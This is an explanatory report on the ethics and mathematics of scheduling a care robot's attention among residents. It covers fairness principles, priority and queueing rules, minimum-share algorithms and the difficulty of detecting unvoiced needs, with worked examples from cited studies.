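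When the robot has to choose repeatedly, giving priority to whoever benefits most per minute of its time becomes harder to accept, because the residents who take longer to help keep having to wait. Equal shares and queues become easier to accept, because each wait is short and the home can make up lost time later.

Repetition also complicates the question of whether many small needs can outweigh one large one. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from the judgment, common to many people, that they would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save that one person rather than spare any number a very minor harm. His principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, allows smaller claims to add up only if each is large enough to be relevant to the largest competing claim. On this view, no number of residents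 who want the television channel changed could outweigh Peter's need for the toilet, but several who are painfully cold might.

The principle concerns different people's claims. A resident who misses a conversation every day bears all of those losses herself, so the home shouldn't dismiss each one as trivial.

### What residents and carers say about fairness

Researchers have hardly asked residents how a robot should choose between them. The closest study is *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025), which used interviews and two focus groups to gather views on a planned robot. The robot would remind residents about therapy, walk with them to the therapy room and hand them over to the therapist. The participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders at one home.

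One resident thought it would be fair to the others for the robot to leave during a therapy session and help someone else. But a resident who is busy with a therapist loses nothing while the robot is away, so the same person might still object to it leaving in the middle of a conversation. A caregiver said that the robot should concentrate on one activity, because hectic reactions would overwhelm residents. Caregivers also worried that some residents could not safely walk back alone, so a robot that leaves would need to return in time or find somebody else to accompany them.

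Another resident preferred to go back alone to avoid burdening the robot too much. A system that relied on requests would treat this politeness as a lack of need. The study reveals less about sharing than its subject might suggest. The interviewers' card for "fairness" defined it as decent behaviour and honesty towards others, so residents talked about courtesy, such as formal forms of address.

Carers in a much larger survey mentioned equality, but they were probably thinking of discrimination. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) recruited 298 caregivers online through Prolific, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. The caregivers watched videos of robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, take vital signs and help people walk, and could then answer open questions about ethics. One caregiver saw no ethical problem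 with the delivery robot "as long as it treats each person equally". Another wanted the robot that helps patients into bed to stay neutral and not assess anyone in a prejudiced way.

American participants who wrote about fairness tended to mention biased data, while those in Mexico and Chile tended to mention who could afford a robot. Participants weren't asked which of two patients should wait, so "equally" could mean equal minutes, equal priority for equal need, or no racism. The survey included no patients, and the caregivers were judging videos, not robots they had worked with.

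A robot can avoid prejudice and still divide its attention unfairly. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 248 publications, reports an argument that robots may help avoid carers' biases because they behave the same way whatever a person's age, race or gender. But a robot that responds in the same way to every request would still not help Vera.

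### Putting the principles in layers

Since each principle fails somewhere, a home could use several in a fixed order. One reasonable proposal has four layers:

1. **Emergencies.** If a resident has fallen, is choking or faces serious lasting harm, the robot stops what it is doing, calls staff and gives whatever help it safely can.
2. **Guaranteed minimum.** The robot next serves any resident who will otherwise miss her minimum for the day or week.
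3. **Urgency with waiting time.** It ranks the remaining requests by urgency, and each request moves up as the resident waits.
4. **Turns.** When claims are about equally strong, or nobody has asked for anything, it visits whoever has gone longest without a visit.

The minimum needs a deadline so that the robot can judge when to put it first. Suppose Joan's minimum is one 30-minute visit by Friday evening. On Tuesday the robot can leave her to see to Vera's drink, because it has three more days to make up the visit. By late Friday afternoon it should stay with Joan while other residents wait for their magazines. On either day, it can still alert a carer for Peter without leaving the room.

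The other principles can adjust the layers. Priority to the worst off could justify a larger minimum for residents whom staff and visitors rarely see. Benefit per minute is a reason not to send the robot where it can't help, and to let it carry two drinks on one trip. A promised visit could keep its place in the queue unless an emergency or a much more urgent request comes up.

Persad and colleagues would object to the strict order. They prefer to balance principles, and they note that the philosopher John Rawls also thought strict ordering inappropriate for distributing particular goods. Under the strict order, Joan's visit late on Friday would come before every request short of an emergency, including one from a resident in considerable discomfort. The best answer is to keep the upper layers small, with few kinds of emergency and a modest minimum, so that the robot decides most cases by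 balancing urgency against waiting time. A strict order is also easier to explain to residents, and Persad and colleagues say that people must be able to understand an allocation system to accept it as legitimate.

Keeping the emergency layer small may be difficult. Persad and colleagues report that some American transplant centres misrepresented how ill their patients were to get organs for them. Care workers who find that saying "emergency" always brings the robot will be tempted to say it more often, perhaps with good intentions.

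### Loneliness against a cold pair of shoulders

People who accept all four layers can still disagree about Joan. Suppose it is Wednesday, so her weekly visit is not yet at risk, and she is telling the robot about her late husband. Ruth feels slightly cold and asks for her cardigan. One carer thinks the robot should go, because a physical need comes before a chat and Joan can finish her story later. Another thinks Ruth can manage for ten minutes and Joan may not feel like talking again today. Both claims fall under urgency and waiting time, where the answer depends on how much weight the home gives to loneliness, and the two carers disagree about that weight.

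Björk describes a hospital nurse who, at the end of a long day, can either replace the needle in one patient's implanted access device or go back to another patient who wanted to explain why he had refused chemotherapy. On Björk's principles, the choice depends a lot on whether the second patient has already had his basic share of time. Any time beyond that share should go to patients according to their healthcare need. Björk would not routinely give extra time to a young man with a harmless tumour who arrives with three closely printed pages of questions.

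Björk's rule seems right for a hospital, where patients come for treatment and soon leave. It may not be right for the care home where Joan lives, because company is part of what a home is for.

Adding more residents makes the disagreement sharper. Suppose eight people are slightly cold, and fetching their cardigans would take up the time for Joan's visit. If her claim is to one conversation on one afternoon, it is about as small as each of theirs, and their eight claims together probably outweigh it. If her claim is to avoid a month without conversation, Voorhoeve's principle may not let the cardigans count against it at all. The home has to decide which description to use, and either can be made to sound natural.

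People also disagree about whether family visits should affect a resident's share of the robot's time. Suppose another resident's daughter comes every day, while Joan sees nobody. Anyone who gives priority to the worst off will want to offer Joan some of that resident's robot time. Someone who believes in an equal minimum will refuse, and so might the daughter, who did not expect her mother to lose time with the robot because of her visits.

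## How does a scheduling rule turn a principle into a queue?

A home that has agreed on its principles still has to express them as numbers, because scheduling software can only compare scores. Software that plans a whole day in advance usually minimises an objective function, a formula that gives every possible schedule a penalty score. Software that schedules minute by minute uses a priority rule, which scores the waiting requests whenever the robot becomes free. The weights in either formula determine which residents wait, so choosing them is an ethical choice, even if an engineer picks them only to make the program run well. The evidence on these formulas comes from simulations, calculations and a few experiments with students and online players, not from residents who share a robot.

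### What counts as a good day of bingo

The Toronto team that built the bingo robot Tangy published an unusually clear example. Tran, Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Robots in Retirement Homes*, planned a day for several robots that host bingo games, remind the players beforehand and set up video calls. Their software looks for the schedule with the lowest value of

f = 500B + 1000(|U| − P) + δ + ε

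Here |U| is the number of residents, P is the total attendance at all bingo games, δ is the total number of minutes between reminders and their games, and ε is the energy the robots use. B is the number of games not played, as the full paper defines it. A shorter conference version by Tran and colleagues defines B as the number of games played, which would mean that every game made the schedule worse. But in their smallest test, with five residents and one game, everyone played and the cost was 192, which is impossible if the game alone cost 500. The worst result also fits the full paper's definition. With 25 residents, five games and no players, the first two terms come to 5 × 500 + 25 × 1000 = 27,500, and the reported cost is 27,554.54.

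The weights determine how much of one goal the software will give up for another. One more player is worth 1,000 minutes of reminder time. To add that player, the software would, if necessary, move nine other players' reminders from 15 minutes before the game to two hours before, the earliest the model allows. Some of the nine might then forget to come, but the formula would still count them as attending. Holding two games of five players instead of one game of ten improves the score by 500, even though it takes a second hour of a robot's time, because the formula penalizes a robot's energy use but not its time.

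Video calls aren't in the formula. The software must schedule every requested call, and bingo gets the remaining time. The largest test had ten half-hour calls for 25 residents, and a resident like Joan, whom nobody calls, would get none of that time.

P counts total attendances, so one resident who plays twice adds as much as two residents who play once each. Reminders and energy would then break the tie, and energy favours residents who live near the robots' routes. The model can prevent this by setting a minimum and maximum number of games for each resident. In the tests the maximum was one, so P did count distinct people. A home that raised the maximum would lose this protection, even with the same formula. It could restore some of it by counting a resident's first game as 1,000 and her second as, say, 400. Two residents who played once each would then add 2,000, and one who played twice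 would add 1,400.

Even with a fixed formula, the outcome depends on how well the computer searches for a schedule. For the home with 25 residents, the best method took less than half a second to find a schedule in which four residents played bingo. Within half an hour it had found one in which all 25 played, and it kept improving the rest of the schedule until minute 56. A general-purpose planner given the same formula and a full hour found no schedule with any bingo in four of the five tests. Computers are faster now, but a robot that must replan because somebody has fallen may have only seconds. Tran and colleagues planned each day before it began and left replanning for later.

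### Who gets asked

A schedule based on residents' wishes depends on someone asking them. In *Robots in Retirement Homes*, another Toronto paper, Booth, Mohamed and colleagues (2017) had robots look for residents between seven and eight in the morning and ask when they were free and whether they wanted to play bingo. The search plan maximises the number of residents found in that hour, based on where each person usually is. The day's schedule then maximises bingo attendance minus 0.01 for each robot recharge, so one player counts as much as a hundred recharges. Every resident gets one video call, which is closer to a guaranteed minimum than giving calls only to residents who request them.

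Maximising the number of residents found puts those who are hard to find at a disadvantage, even though the rule sounds neutral. Ten minutes in a lounge where three people usually sit will tend to find more residents than ten minutes looking for one person who wanders. If she is hard to find today, she will probably be hard to find tomorrow, so the robot could miss her every morning. The home could correct for this by giving extra weight to anyone the robot missed the day before.

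Booth and colleagues tested the system on one floor of a university building, with up to three robots and ten students standing in for residents. The longest search took 36 minutes, well within the hour. But during the searches the robots correctly identified only 55% to 67% of the people, partly because some stood too close to walls or corners.

### Newer formulas

More recent planners are mostly for hospitals, and measure lateness or staff shortages instead of the number of bingo players. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, simulated robot deliveries using 33,079 recorded transport requests from a German university hospital. Their main measure multiplies each delivery's minutes of lateness by a weight (4 for specimens, 1 for everything else) and adds up the results. Waiting adds nothing to the total until the deadline, so a ward can wait 119 minutes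 for supplies due within 120. After the deadline, one supply delivery that is an hour late adds as much as six that are each ten minutes late. Many people would think the single long delay is worse, which a simple sum can't reflect. The hospital's records didn't include what was being carried, so the researchers had to assume how many requests were urgent.

Their results show that a scheduling rule can disrupt work its formula leaves out. People still have to load, unload and clean the robots, but the lateness measure doesn't count interruptions to their other work. Under a rule that minimised lateness, 46% of robot trips began when no human transporter was idle, compared with 18% when the simulation chose trips at random. The researchers then let a robot set off only if idle workers could help it. This halved the calls to staff and also reduced lateness, mostly because fewer robots set off.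 Average lateness was lowest when people carried everything.

The fairness term in a scheduling formula may apply to staff rather than patients. Ghorbani-Moghadam and Khalili-Amirabadi (2026), in *Bi-Objective Receding-Horizon Scheduling of Nurses and Hospital Service Robots*, used invented data to plan nurses' shifts and robots' tasks together. Their fairness term is the gap in working hours between the busiest and least busy nurse. That gap is worth measuring, but a manager buying "fair scheduling" should check whether it means fair to staff or to patients. In one test, giving the term more weight raised the number of night shifts from three to five and tripled the penalty for assigning nurses to shifts they disliked.

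The same study shows how a total can improve while something important gets worse. In one test, the planner had to keep the total weighted shortage of care below a limit. With nurses alone, the total was 59.5. When the software planned nurses and robots together, the total fell to 53.7, because the shortage of robot services dropped from 20.2 to 6.4. But the shortage of nursing skills rose from 39.3 to 47.3. Because the formula adds the two shortages together, this result counts as an improvement, even though a patient who needed a skilled nurse might be worse off.

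### Four requests and one carer

To compare priority rules, suppose an AI assistant decides the order in which one carer answers calls, ignoring walking time for now. At minute 0, Ada asks for company, which will take 15 minutes. Cora is due a drink at the same time, which will take 4 minutes, but she cannot call. At minute 2, Ben asks for help getting to the toilet, which will take 5 minutes. At minute 6, a sensor detects that Dev may have fallen, and checking on him will take 2 minutes.

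The table shows how many minutes each of them waits for the carer to arrive. The strict classes are, in order, falls, toilet, drinks and company. In the last row, only a fall can interrupt another task.

| Rule | Ada (company) | Ben (toilet) | Cora (drink) | Dev (possible fall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served, calls and alerts only | 0 | 13 | Not in the queue | 14 |
| First come, first served, including due times | 0 | 17 | 15 | 18 |
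| Shortest task first | 11 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Strict classes, no interruptions | 11 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Strict classes, only falls interrupt | 11 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

First come, first served does badly here because the longest task happens to come first. Entering Cora's drink at its due time puts her in the queue but ties her with Ada, so the programmer also needs a rule for ties. In the table, Ada goes first. If Cora goes first, she waits 0 minutes instead of 15 and Ada waits 4, while Ben and Dev wait as long as before. Many programs would break the tie in favor of whoever comes first in the list of residents, which could be alphabetical.

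Shortest first and strict classes without interruptions produce the same order here, but only because the urgent tasks in this example are short. If Ben also needed a change of clothes, helping him would take 20 minutes. With shortest first, the carer would then sit with Ada before going to Ben, who would wait 19 minutes. With strict classes, he would still wait only 2 minutes. A home that tested the software on an ordinary afternoon might not find out which of the two rules it used.

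Ben's longer visit also shows why strict classes may need interruptions. Without them, the carer would stay with Ben until minute 24, and Dev would lie on the floor for 18 minutes even though his alert is in the highest class. If falls can interrupt, the carer leaves Ben at minute 6 and comes back at minute 8. Leaving him is probably right if he is safely seated, but not if he is halfway to the toilet and holding her arm. The software would have to detect which situation Ben is in, or let the carer decide.

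### Letting priority grow

Under strict classes, Ada's request stays at the bottom however long she waits, but accumulating priority lets it rise. Each kind of request has a rate, and a request's score is that rate multiplied by the time the person has waited. When the carer is free, she goes to the person with the highest score. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Selection in an Emergency Department* (Furian, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes the same rule for emergency patients.

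Suppose toilet requests earn 3 points a minute and requests for company earn 1. On a busier afternoon, Ada is still waiting for company at minute 30, so her request has 30 points. A toilet request made at minute t has 3(30 − t) points, which is less than 30 if t is greater than 20. So at minute 30, Ada's request outranks any toilet request made after minute 20.

Ada still leads at minute 30, when a toilet request made at minute 22 has 24 points, but the request catches up with her at minute 33. If the carer becomes free at minute 34, she goes to the toilet request. If she becomes free at minute 30, she sits with Ada for 15 minutes, and the other resident waits until minute 45. That is a 23-minute wait, which is probably too long. The rule compares how long people have waited so far and ignores how long the next task will keep the others waiting. Allowing toilet requests to interrupt company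 would prevent this, but it would cut Ada's visit short.

The rule has a more serious problem with falls. A newly detected fall has a score of zero, whatever its rate, because the person has not waited yet. With a very high rate, it would overtake everything else within a minute or so, but if the carer became free before then, she would walk past Dev to chat with Ada. Emergencies therefore need a separate class that always comes before the requests that accumulate points.

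The rates let a home choose between the two simpler rules. Bilodeau and Stanford (2020), in *High-Priority Expected Waiting Times in the Delayed Accumulating Priority Queue*, explain that equal rates produce first come, first served, while a rate of zero for the lower-priority class produces strict priority. They also study a version where less urgent requests start to earn points only after a delay. If Ada's points began after 20 minutes, she would have 10 at minute 30 and would outrank only toilet requests made in roughly the last three minutes. But they show that for some waiting-time targets, no delay always works better.

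Oz, Shneer and Ziedins (2020) prove in *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* that when the queue is long, average waits settle in inverse proportion to the rates at which requests earn points. Requests that earn 3 points a minute will wait about a third as long as requests that earn 1. Staff and residents can therefore discuss the rates by asking how many minutes of waiting for company are as bad as one minute of waiting for the toilet.

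A machine-learned rule may do better than a simple score. Furian and colleagues trained one on near-optimal schedules for a simulated emergency department, and it beat accumulating priority in most of the settings they tried. It could take into account factors such as queue length and time of day. But the developers still had to choose which performance measure the schedules should optimise, so learning doesn't remove the ethical choice. The rule's decisions are also harder to explain to Ada, who could work out her own score under accumulating priority with a watch.

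### Requests that never reach the front

Engineers call it starvation when low-priority requests never get served because more important ones keep arriving. In a care home, it would mostly affect keeping residents company, which staff already drop first when they run short of time.

The next table shows how starvation develops. It applies the standard formulas that Oz and colleagues use to one carer who handles three classes of request, with tasks that take five minutes on average. High- and middle-priority requests each take up a third of her time throughout. Only low-priority requests increase, which raises the share of time she is busy from 70% to 95%. The figures are average waits in minutes for high, middle and low requests.

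| Rule | Carer busy 70% of the time | Carer busy 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 12, 12, 12 | 95, 95, 95 |
| Strict classes | 5, 16, 35 | 7, 21, 285 |
| Accumulating priority, rates 3, 2 and 1 | 10, 13, 19 | 57, 82, 155 |
| Accumulating for high and middle, low always last | 9, 12, 35 | 12, 16, 285 |

When the carer has time to spare, accumulating priority looks best. Compared with strict classes, it cuts the low class's average wait from 35 minutes to 19 and adds only five minutes to the high class's. When she is nearly always busy, the extra low-priority requests raise the high class's average wait under accumulating priority to 57 minutes, which is far too long for someone who needs the toilet. Strict classes keep that wait at 7 minutes, but the low class then waits nearly five hours. These are long-run averages, and a real shift would end before the queue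 reached them, but the differences between the two rules would run in the same direction.

Reordering the tasks could not make all three waits short. If tasks in every class take equally long on average and nobody interrupts them, the waits, weighted by how much work each class brings, add up to the same total in any order. This result is called a conservation law, and Bilodeau and Stanford use it in their calculations. Putting short tasks first can reduce the average wait, as it did for Ben and Dev, but otherwise a priority rule only moves waiting from one group to another.

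Oz and colleagues suggest the mixture in the last row, in which the higher classes accumulate priority and the lowest class always comes last. They were writing about health services overwhelmed by COVID-19, where it makes sense to protect the sickest patients almost regardless of the harm to the others. But a care home may be short of staff every week of the year. If company is always in the lowest class, the mixture would protect Ben and leave Ada alone permanently.

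Oz and colleagues note that affordable private treatment can keep a public queue from growing without limit, because patients who tire of waiting may go elsewhere. Residents have no such alternative. A resident who gives up waiting for help to the toilet may try to walk there alone. The queue then looks shorter, although she still needs help and could fall.

Average waits can also mislead when people get worse in the queue. *Waiting time analysis in a finite-capacity multi-server systems with dynamic priorities* (2026) uses a mathematical model of patients who may deteriorate and move into the urgent class. It finds that giving the urgent class more priority can shorten waits for both classes, because patients who deteriorate then get help quickly. If Vera became dehydrated while waiting and a carer then came quickly, that measure would count her short wait as a good result even though her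 condition had worsened. A home should therefore also count how many requests became urgent while waiting.

Strict classes also stop working if too many requests are in the upper ones. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026) simulates an AI assistant that reorders patients at a busy outpatient department. The assistant moved about 111 of 161 seemingly low-urgency patients to higher classes, and the high-urgency class grew from 36 patients to about 178. High-urgency patients then waited an average of 52 minutes, well above the usual target of 30. Under a fixed rule, the much smaller high-urgency group waited an average of 1 minute. Even if every upgrade was correct, which is a separate issue, high-urgency patients can't all be seen quickly when they make up nearly half the queue.

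### Reserving a share for each person

A minimum-share rule prevents starvation by reserving some of the robot's turns for each person. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds such a rule to the multi-armed bandit, a well-known kind of learning algorithm. The algorithm is named after the problem of a gambler who must choose between slot machines, or one-armed bandits, without knowing which pays best. In the paper's version, each person is a machine, and the payoff is how well the person does with what the robot provides.

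The basic algorithm gives each turn to the person with the highest score, which is their average payoff so far plus an uncertainty bonus, 2√(ln T / n), where T is the total number of turns and n is the number this person has had. The bonus is large for people the robot has rarely chosen, so the robot tries everyone for a while. As it learns, it gives very few further turns to people with low payoffs. Claure and colleagues prevent this by guaranteeing each person a minimum share of turns, v. With two people and a minimum of 25%, the algorithm works in blocks of four turns. It reserves one turn in each block for each person and gives the other two to whoever has the higher score.

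They also describe a version that picks people partly at random, so that everyone gets the minimum on average. Reserved turns are safer for a care home, since an unlucky run of random picks could leave Joan without a visit for weeks. A home with 20 residents could reserve one turn in every 40 for each resident, which would use half the robot's turns and leave the rest for other priorities. The home would still have to make the turns similar in length, because a two-minute visit and a half-hour one would both count as a turn.

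To test the algorithm, Claure and colleagues recruited 290 people online and analysed data from 282. Participants played Tetris in pairs, and the software decided who would control the next seven blocks. Each player's minimum share of turns was 25%, 33% or 50%. The weaker player in each pair trusted the software more when the minimum was 33% than when it was 25%. Trust was also higher at 50% than at 25%, but that difference could have been due to chance. The researchers had expected fairer shares to lower the team's score, since the stronger player would get fewer turns. They found no significant difference in scores, possibly because weaker players tried less hard when they rarely got a turn.

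Ratings of fairness didn't differ significantly between the three minimum shares, and one player thought the better player deserved more turns. That is reasonable in Tetris, where both players want the same high score, but a resident gains nothing when the robot gives her turn to somebody who responds better. The study is weak evidence about care homes because the players were 36 years old on average, never met a physical robot and lost only turns in a game.

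The payoff would be the hardest part to transfer from Tetris, where the score measures what the team wants. In a care home, an engineer might use something easy to record, such as how long a resident talks to the robot. The unreserved turns would then go to the most talkative residents, and Vera would get only her minimum. A home that can't define a payoff it trusts could still use the reserved turns and assign the rest by urgency.

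The timing of turns may matter as well as their number. In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), Claure, Candon and colleagues asked people several times during a game how fair a robot was, and found that their answers depended on when it had acted unfairly. A resident who waits all morning may feel neglected even if the robot makes up her share by evening. *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions* (2024), an overview of related experiments, reports that people who received more from a machine felt empowered over their teammates. If residents react the same way, an uneven schedule could affect how they treat each other.

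### Interruptions, distance and yesterday's losses

Whether to interrupt a visit depends on who is calling and how much of the visit is left. Suppose the carer goes to Ada first, at minute 0. If Ben calls at minute 2, Ada's visit has 13 minutes to run, so leaving at once saves him a 13-minute wait and interrupts her visit for five minutes. If he calls at minute 14, leaving saves him one minute and spoils the end of her conversation. A rule that lets toilet requests interrupt company should therefore make an exception when the visit is nearly over.

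Interruptions take longer when the robot has farther to travel. Tran and colleagues assume that their robots travel 20 metres a minute. If one of them leaves Ada for a two-minute job 60 metres away, it spends three minutes travelling each way, so it is away from her for eight minutes. Staff move faster than robots. Siwek and Świetlicka put people's walking speed at 72 metres a minute and robots' driving speed at 54, before delays at lifts.

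Distance can also change the order. If the software puts the shortest task first and counts travel as part of the task, a drink that takes four minutes to serve becomes a seven-minute task when the resident is 60 metres away and the robot moves at Tangy's speed. A five-minute task next door would then come first. This penalises the resident at the end of the corridor, much as a nearest-first rule does. The software could leave travel time out of the score and use it only to predict when the robot will arrive, but the robot would then spend more of its day in corridors and have slightly less time for everyone.

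For urgent requests, the software also has to check whether the robot can get there in time. A rule in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) sends a robot on an urgent delivery only if the trip should take no more than 75% of the time left before the deadline. If a specimen is due in 20 minutes, the robot can go only if the trip should take 15 minutes or less. A care home could use a similar margin and pass the request to staff immediately if the robot is too far away.

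After an interruption, the software has to replan the rest of the day, as *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes for a robot that looks after one person. The day's plan includes meals, medicine and entertainment, but a request for help with the toilet can interrupt them and force a new plan. This only rearranges that person's own day, but when a robot looks after several residents, a new plan can take away a visit that another resident was expecting.

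The hospital planner by Ghorbani-Moghadam and Khalili-Amirabadi makes a new plan each day. It carries over the nurses' hours, their night shifts and the charge in the robots' batteries, but not which wards went short of care. A care home's software would need to carry over the time each resident has missed. Otherwise, if Joan missed time one day, she would start the next with the same priority as residents who had a long visit.

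## How can a robot tell whose need is greatest?

Scheduling software compares residents using numbers for need and urgency, which it has to estimate from calls, speech, sensors, care plans, health records and staff reports. Researchers do not appear to have tested how well a robot can rank the needs of several residents. The evidence comes instead from interviews with residents and nurses, and from tests in which language models assessed written descriptions of patients.

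### What each source misses

Most of the entries in this table rest on reasoning, and a particular home may have other gaps.

| Source | What it detects best | Whose need it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Call button | Needs that a resident notices and wants help with | Residents who can't find, press or remember the button, or who dislike asking |
| Speech | What a resident wants, and sometimes how badly | Residents with aphasia, a weak voice or an unfamiliar dialect |
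| Sensors | Falls, movement, wet bedding, changes in pulse | Residents who are lonely, or in pain but lying still |
| Care plan | Regular needs, such as drinks and turning | Residents whose condition has changed since the last review |
| Health record | Diagnoses, medication, earlier falls | Residents whose problems nobody has assessed or written down |
| Staff reports | Small changes in someone the carer knows well | Residents whom staff see briefly or find difficult |

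Adding more sources has limited benefit because several of them can leave out the same person's need. Staff write the care plan and much of the health record, so if they overlook Vera's thirst, both documents will probably omit it. Information also gets lost at shift handovers. One of the Italian nurses Sist and colleagues interviewed said this happens with details about patients with delirium.

*AI Triage in Primary Care* reports that software for interpreting language is very sensitive to dialect and limited English, and that evaluations rarely take this into account. Developers also tend to have too little data on older adults, the people a care home robot would mostly be listening to.

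### Residents who cannot call

Hospitals assume that patients can use the call system to get help. *Perspectives of staff nurses* points out that cognitive impairment, poor sight and reduced mobility can all make this difficult. A resident with dementia may forget what the button is for, or press it and forget why by the time someone comes.

Some residents find other ways to get attention. *Good care and adverse effects* describes a Swedish care home where a resident banged a drinking glass on her wheelchair tray when she wanted staff. A nurse said some of the other residents did this too. Ellen, who was almost a hundred, had a plastic lever that made her alarm button easier to press. Staff also had to keep her door open between breakfast and dinner, though an open door helps only when somebody walks past. A robot that counts only button presses would miss the resident banging her glass.

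Vera's stroke left her with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. People with aphasia can also have trouble understanding questions, and may say yes when they mean no. A robot could show Vera pictures of a cup and a toilet, then check her answer by asking in a different way. That takes time, and if the software stops waiting for a reply after five seconds, it will record that she wanted nothing.

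A deaf resident can press the button but may not hear the robot ask what she needs. In *Needs in Nursing Homes and Their Relation with Cognitive and Functional Decline*, a survey of 175 residents, 67% had unmet eyesight or hearing needs. Twelve residents could not understand the survey's questions, so staff and an evaluator judged their needs instead. Translation software may help residents who speak another language, but it could work poorly for someone whose dementia leads her to mix two languages in a sentence.

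A resident's silence is weaker evidence that they need nothing if they rarely call when they need help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Peter and Vera each have a 30% chance of needing something this hour. When Peter needs help he calls 90% of the time, but Vera manages to signal only 5% of the time. If neither has called, the chance that Peter needs something is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.70), or about 4%. For Vera it is 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.70), or about 29%. Software that treats no call as no need would put both chances at zero, but a robot with nothing else to do should check on Vera.

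In *Exploring Factors Influencing Nursing Task Prioritization for Supportive Information System Design* (Iwamoto, Toyama and colleagues, 2026), a nurse in Japan says she puts patients who cannot express themselves first, in case something urgent happens. A nurse in the study by Sist and colleagues ranked pain highly because people often can't say that they have it. Staff can estimate pain without asking, using scales such as PAINAD, which scores breathing, facial expression and other behaviour in people with advanced dementia. A robot with a camera might be able to prompt a carer to do such an assessment, although someone whose face is still may be in pain.

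### Residents who do not want to bother anyone

Many residents who could call for help don't. In *Needs and Needs Communication of Nursing Home Residents with Depressive Symptoms*, residents said they kept their needs to themselves because overworked staff reacted to requests with irritation. Chinese-speaking residents interviewed during the pandemic for *Lockdown through a Chinese lens* were reluctant to *máfan*, or trouble, staff and relatives. One had watched staff help others out of bed and thought their job was hard enough already.

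Other residents have learned not to expect much. *Comparisons on factors affecting residents fulfilling self-determination* describes a woman with a physical disability who rang for help to get to the toilet, waited half an hour and said she would just accept it. The paper interprets her tolerance as a sign of vulnerability and fear of reprisal. A resident in *Aged care residents' prioritization of care* said that people could press their buzzers "and nothing happens". If residents stop pressing for this reason, the call log will show fewer calls even though they may need as much help as before.

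People can remain reluctant to use an alarm even after a fall. *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor* followed people over 90 and found that some did not wear their alarms, while others fell and decided not to use them. One woman hung hers on the back of a chair because she didn't "have to wear it yet". Another refused to have one in case it kept going off by mistake, and she often left her kitchen and bathroom lights off for fear of pulling the alarm cord instead.

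Asking people how they are may not reveal who needs help most. In *An organisation working mainly reactively instead of proactively*, a study of home care, one older woman's relative said the woman claimed to manage more than she did and refused help when staff offered it. Participants in *Implementing falls prevention patient education in hospitals* thought men were especially reluctant to ring for help, though this was an impression and not based on a count of calls.

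Relatives can speak up for a resident, but they hold back too. A family member in the Chinese-speaking study sometimes needed something done but worried about making things harder for staff. In the study of self-determination, a relative of a woman with dementia said the woman's preferences were "not really discussed" with staff.

A robot might make asking for help easier, since some people may feel less guilty about troubling a machine. But one resident in Zhong and Schmiedel's study did not want to burden the robot either. The robot would probably do better to offer something specific. If it arrives with tea and juice and asks Joan which she would like, she doesn't have to decide whether she deserves a visit.

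### What happens if the robot ignores claims of urgency

Software that relies on what residents say also gives them a reason to exaggerate. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) describes an imaginary hospital where one robot looks after up to three patients in separate rooms. Patients send requests for anything from a glass of water to resuscitation. Each request has a priority, but the system withholds it from the robot because patients might otherwise claim the highest priority every time. The robot knows only how probable each task is, and learns what the patient wants on arrival.

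If the robot doesn't receive patients' own ratings of how urgent their needs are, nobody gains by exaggerating. This also protects people who play down their needs. But it seriously disadvantages a patient whose need really is unusual.

Suppose 95% of requests from Room 1 are for water, which has an importance of 1, and 5% are for chest pain, which has an importance of 50. The average importance of a request from Room 1 is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 50, or 3.45. Requests from Room 2 are always for help to the toilet, with an importance of 5. If both patients call, a robot that ranks calls by average importance goes to Room 2 first. That is usually the better choice, but when the patient in Room 1 has chest pain, she waits while the robot helps with a less urgent problem, even though she could have changed the order by saying "chest pain".

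Her report would be useful even if she often exaggerated. Suppose she always reports real chest pain and sometimes claims it when she only wants water. With these numbers, the robot should still go to Room 1 first when she claims chest pain, unless she makes the false claim more than about 59% of the times she is merely thirsty. Few patients are likely to be that dishonest. Baum and colleagues call their hospital a toy example, so they may not intend the rule for real wards, and they did not test how patients would respond to it.

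A home could instead let residents say what they need and have carers record what they find when they respond. The software could then learn how reliable each resident's claims are. This is risky for someone with dementia who calls thirty times a day for reassurance. The software would learn that her calls are rarely urgent, and would rank her low on the day she falls and calls for help. A safer system would use a resident's record only to order minor requests, and would have every report of a fall, chest pain or choking checked.

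### Two falls and 35 false alarms

Fall sensors raise false alarms, which can far outnumber the real falls. Suppose the residents of a home have two real falls a week. The sensors detect 90% of them, or 1.8 a week on average, but also raise 35 false alarms a week when somebody drops a cushion or kneels to look for a slipper. Only about 5% of the 36.8 alerts are real. Because falls are rare compared with all the other movements in the building, most alerts can be false even when the supplier truthfully advertises 90% detection.

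If each check takes a carer five minutes, answering every alert takes just over three hours a week, enough time for six half-hour conversations with Joan. The checks may still be worthwhile, since the carer finds one real fall for about every 97 minutes spent checking false alarms, and a person who can't get up could otherwise lie there for hours. But some alerts are more disruptive than others. An alert at night may take the only carer on the floor away from someone she is helping in bed.

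The robot could check each alert before calling the carer, which would save the carer's time but take up some of its own. If alerts come at random through the day and night, one will interrupt about a tenth of half-hour visits. If the robot were visiting Joan at the time, she would lose part of her conversation, usually because a cushion had set off a false alert.

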